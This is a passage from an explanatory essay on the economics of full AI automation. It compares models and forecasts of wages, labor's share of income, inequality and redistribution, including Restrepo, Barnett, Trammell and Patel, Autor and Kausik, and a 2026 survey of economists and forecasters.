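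Restrepo and Barnett differ mostly over land. Restrepo assumes constant returns to compute and labor alone, so compute can grow without limit and can feed and house people without running out of land. He acknowledges that his proof fails if other finite resources matter, because the zone without AGI would have to compete for them. He expects the damage to be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues reply that his result would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labor.

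Korinek and Suh's work gives Barnett some formal support here. When they add a fixed input that receives 10% of income, investment eventually stops being worthwhile, and wages fall to the return on a unit of capital even though some tasks always remain for people. With their parameters, that return is 0.14, compared with a floor of 0.5 without the fixed input.

Restrepo and Barnett also differ on the limits of technology. In Restrepo's model, if AI does scientific research, technology improves without end and production wages rise with it forever, even as labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Barnett argues that physical limits prevent technology from improving forever.

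Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes a different assumption. If no amount of compute can replace people in some essential physical work, labor keeps a positive share of income. This is an argument that full automation might not happen, not about what would follow it. In Bara's numerical example, physical work can be automated but takes a lot of compute to automate, and compute grows only 22% a year. AI takes over physical work after about 92 years, some 80 years after cognitive work. If compute instead grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the capacity to run agents, the 92 years would shrink to about 12.

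### Living on something other than wages

Barnett's forecast covered only wages, and even in January 2025 he was broadly optimistic about welfare. *Life after work*, which he wrote with colleagues, compares humanity's future to Qatar to illustrate how people could prosper despite collapsing wages. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, and citizens receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month. However, Qatar's wealth comes largely from state-owned natural gas, so the comparison holds only if the public owns or taxes the AI workforce.

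Their case for private income is that most families own some assets, and that a small holding would be enough in a much richer world. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give reasons to doubt that this would cover everyone. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. About half the wealth of the poorer half is real estate, mostly their own homes, which would be of little use for robot factories.

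The rest would depend on transfers. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if output rose tenfold and American tax revenue rose in proportion, Social Security could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year from age 18. But Social Security depends mainly on a tax on wages. If labor's share of output fell to a tenth of its current level, that tax would raise no more than it does now, and the new revenue would have to come from capital.

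They expect governments to collect it. Social spending in rich countries rose from less than 10% of output in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in the 21st, which they take as evidence that the wealthy cannot block redistribution. Trammell has suggested that automation might encourage redistribution, since heavy taxes on robots' owners would not discourage anyone from working. Thompson and colleagues worry instead that shareholders in AI firms could gain overwhelming political power.

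Barnett and colleagues call the risk of destitution "quite small", at least for citizens of high-income democracies. Poorer countries have less to redistribute. Their main way of catching up has been to import capital and know-how that make underused workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove it.

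## What economists and forecasters expect

Barnett, Trammell and Restrepo all start from an economy in which machines can do every job. Many economists doubt that AI will get there soon, which is a separate question from what would happen to wages if it did. On the wage question, some object that a falling labor share has so far been good for wages, and some expect people to keep paying for human work even when machines could do it.

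### How much AI will automate soon

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, treat this as the most skeptical view in the field. Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of work that AI affects by how much AI cuts its cost. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, illustrate the same accounting. Suppose AI can help with 30% of the tasks people do, firms use it 40% of the time, and it lowers the cost by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36%. Labor's share is 0.6, so productivity rises by

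0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3%

Acemoglu's inputs were much smaller. He thought most of the tasks AI could then help with were worth little or could not yet be done reliably by AI. Aghion and Bunel made a task-based estimate from what GPT-4 could do and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, at least seven times his estimate, so the result depends heavily on the inputs. All of these inputs describe the AI of a few years ago. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, and Korinek and colleagues warn that it may be too inaccurate for large ones. Setting the share of affected tasks to 100% would not give a valid estimate for full automation.

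In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, still listed Acemoglu among "the patient" in the debate about AI and jobs. But his view of labor's share of income is closer to that of the Epoch authors. According to Karger and colleagues, he thinks the most plausible outcome is that productivity rises while labor's share falls.

### What a falling labor share has done to wages

Autor and Kausik argue that a smaller labor share can mean a higher wage. Workers get a smaller fraction of output, but capital, which is plentiful, does more of the producing, so output grows. In the simplest version of their production function,

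wage = λ × A × k^(1−λ)

where λ is labor's share, k is capital per hour of work and A is technology. The wage is highest when λ equals 1/ln k. With an illustrative $200 of capital per hour of work, that is about 19%:

| Labor share | Wage (60% share = 100) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 100 |
| 40% | 192 |
| 19% | 278 |
| 5% | 154 |
| 2% | 72 |
| 0% | 0 |

Autor and Kausik fitted a slightly more general function to data from the United States and eleven other rich countries. They estimate that labor's share is above its wage-maximizing level in all twelve. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share raises the average wage by about 2.4%, and the falling share contributed 15.7% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries, labor's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

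This does not settle what happens under full automation. In Autor and Kausik's equations, the wage is zero when labor's share is zero, however much capital there is. In the table, workers are worse off than at the start once their share drops below about 3%. More capital per worker would raise the wage in every row except the last, so the path of wages as labor's share falls depends on whether capital grows fast enough to compensate, which Barnett and Trammell were already debating. Autor and Kausik also assume constant returns to scale, which rules out Barnett's fixed land, and they estimate that capital and labor are gross complements, whereas full automation would make them substitutes.

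I would also be wary of the historical estimate, because it depends on the unit in which capital is measured.

If capital is measured in dollars, $200 per hour has a logarithm of 5.3, and the formula implies that cutting labor's share from 60% raises the wage. In thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.2, its logarithm is negative, and the formula implies that cutting labor's share lowers the wage. The results conflict because the formula holds A fixed while λ changes, and holding A fixed means something different in each unit. Trammell objected to Korinek and Suh's wage calculation on similar grounds.

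Autor and Kausik note that their result covers the average wage, so some workers could still lose. It also assumes competitive markets. They would expect wages to fall if labor's share is falling because firms have gained market power.

### Whether people will keep paying for human work

Imas bases his case for labor on what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that buyers value partly because a person was involved. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas objects to treating ballerinas as the typical example. A doctor, for example, fills out insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. If AI did everything except talk to patients, and patients would pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person, the job would belong to the relational sector.

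Imas and his colleagues tested for such a preference by selling art prints for real money. When only one copy existed, buyers valued a human-made print much more highly than an AI-made one. With 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Imas takes this as evidence that buyers want a connection with the artist. The result also suggests that the premium for human work shrinks when the work is mass-produced, so the premium may protect a tutor better than an illustrator. Imas doesn't claim to know how large the sector would be, since nobody has collected data on what people would pay to keep a human in most jobs.

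In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human work could be enough to keep labor's share high. He supposes that a consumer's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is machine-made goods and L is human-made ones. Machines can provide up to ten points of satisfaction and people only one. But prices depend on the value of one more unit, and the value of another machine-made good falls quickly as they become plentiful. With L fixed at 1, people spend 9% of their budget on human work when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

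Trammell still expects such preferences only to slow the fall in labor's share. Land, patents and historical artifacts would also stay scarce. Armies, lawyers and advertisers might keep buying more machines because their rivals do. Enjoying human work also takes time, and even a free play may not be worth seeing if it means missing much better entertainment.

His main reason is that inventors keep finding new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people bought new inventions such as cars and smartphones, and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of American output. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, even though its maker could limit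 supply.

The analogies are suggestive, but they come from a time when people still had to make the new goods. Trammell concedes that human performers might be an exception, since people would rather watch humans than computers play chess. He also notes that the simplest models imply wages rise even as labor's share of income falls, though he thinks wages could fall to zero if nobody wanted to spend time on human services.

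A preference for human work matters less for growth than for labor's share of income. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for a one-time surge in output allows for some tasks that only people do, and output could rise 100-fold with people still doing a tenth of tasks. But under the same assumptions, nearly all spending on tasks would go to that tenth. Their calculation therefore supports explosive growth in this case, but not a collapse in labor's share.

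### Whether labor's share would go all the way to zero

The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Historically, more hammers made each hammer less valuable and each worker's labor more valuable, so capital's share of income did not keep rising. Once robots can replace workers, Trammell and Patel expect capital's share to approach 100%.

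Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, the United States is at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think income inequality could reach about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. This is because they expect automation to make company shares more valuable, and ownership of shares is more concentrated than wealth as a whole. They conclude that little short of a global, highly progressive tax on capital would stop inequality from becoming extreme.

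In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but argues that labor's share would reach zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital grew without limit. For capital to keep growing, its return must always cover depreciation and the 3–5% a year that savers want for delaying spending. Suppose a robot earns 40% of its price each year and loses 30% of its value. The owner keeps 10% and buys more robots. If faster progress makes robots obsolete sooner and the loss rises to 38%, the owner keeps only 2%, less than savers want, and stops buying more. Capital's share might then settle at 60% or 70%.

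Albrecht's treatment of perfect substitutes is less convincing. He says labor would become worthless no matter how much capital there was. But if one robot always replaces one worker, the worker can still earn what the robot earns, and labor's share approaches zero only as robots multiply. His point about depreciation therefore matters in both cases. Its omission is a real gap in Trammell and Patel's essay, though it is less important whether labor's share falls to zero or only close to it. Trammell notes that a share stuck below 5% would concentrate wealth and influence almost as much as a share of zero.

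Albrecht also warns that taxing capital would leave workers with less equipment, which would hurt them as long as they still need it to be productive.

### What surveyed economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues, who include Trammell, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey, which took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first overall and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

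- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day software jobs, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

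Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. The median forecasts for 2050 were:

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
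| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists expect it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute only about 10 million of the jobs lost in the rapid scenario to AI.

There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, gives economists' 80% ranges for 2050 in the rapid scenario as 1–7% for growth and 45.5–61% for participation. Even the top of the growth range is far below the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. The most common reason economists gave for their forecasts was that powerful technologies spread slowly, as electricity and computers did. They also cited aging, trade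 wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers.

The surveyed economists expect labor's share to fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 50% in 2050, or to 45% in the rapid scenario, where AI experts expect 40%. The survey had no question about wages, but the economists' other answers can be used to estimate them. Their growth forecasts imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. Combined with a lower labor share and fewer workers, this implies average pay about 19% higher than in the overall forecast. The estimate is rough because the medians come from separate questions and may not fit together exactly, but it suggests that these economists expect faster AI progress to raise wages while lowering labor's share. They also expect median household income to reach $100,000 after inflation in the rapid scenario, compared with $93,175 in their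 overall forecast.

Karger and colleagues asked why the forecasts differ. Disagreement about what happens within a given scenario accounts for 19% of the total variation in economists' forecasts of growth in 2050, while disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.3%. For participation, the figures are 40% and 0.2%. Most of the remaining variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree more about the effects of capable AI than about its arrival.

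I think that conclusion is only partly justified.

The scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not over the following twenty years. Two economists could agree on the scenario and still give very different forecasts for 2050 because one expects full automation by 2045 and the other expects progress to stall after 2030. The calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. It also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it cannot separate out disagreement about which of the two is more likely.

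Other reasons for caution are that only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey and that the forecasting page displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled answers toward past trends. In a separate panel in February 2026, respondents thought the rapid scenario more likely but gave much the same economic forecasts.

Above all, the rapid scenario falls short of full automation. In it, AI surpasses people at most but not all tasks, and respondents could assume that regulation or habit would delay its use. Because of the Baumol effect, whether the last few tasks are automated can greatly affect growth and labor's share of income. An economist could expect 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario and still accept everything Erdil and Besiroglu say about full automation.

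### Two forecasts from late 2026

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to the page for a debate published on November 27, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In an earlier discussion with Barnett (*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*), Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% was around 2055–2060, while Barnett's was 2035–2040. The two questions differ, but Erdil's arguments imply that growth should pass 5% well before full automation, so his expectations have probably shifted at least 15 years earlier.

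Forecast dates depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited by Karger and colleagues, the median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047. Trammell reports that AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labor is soon after 2100.

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The share falls to 59.4% in the modest scenario and 56.1% in the substantial one, according to i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*. The economists in Karger's survey expected a drop of only about 3.5 points by 2030, even with rapid progress.

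In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but workers receive three-quarters of their former share of it, so their total income is about 1% lower. Pay is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Wages in this model depend on how quickly the economy can add capital. In the substantial scenario, before allowing for unemployment, the average wage would rise by 5.5% if capital adjusted fully, but it rises by only 1.9% because capital expands slowly and its owners can charge more for it. With even less new capital, wages could fall, much as Barnett fears they might in the near term. But Korinek and colleagues leave out robots and stop at 2030, so people in the model can still move into physical work.
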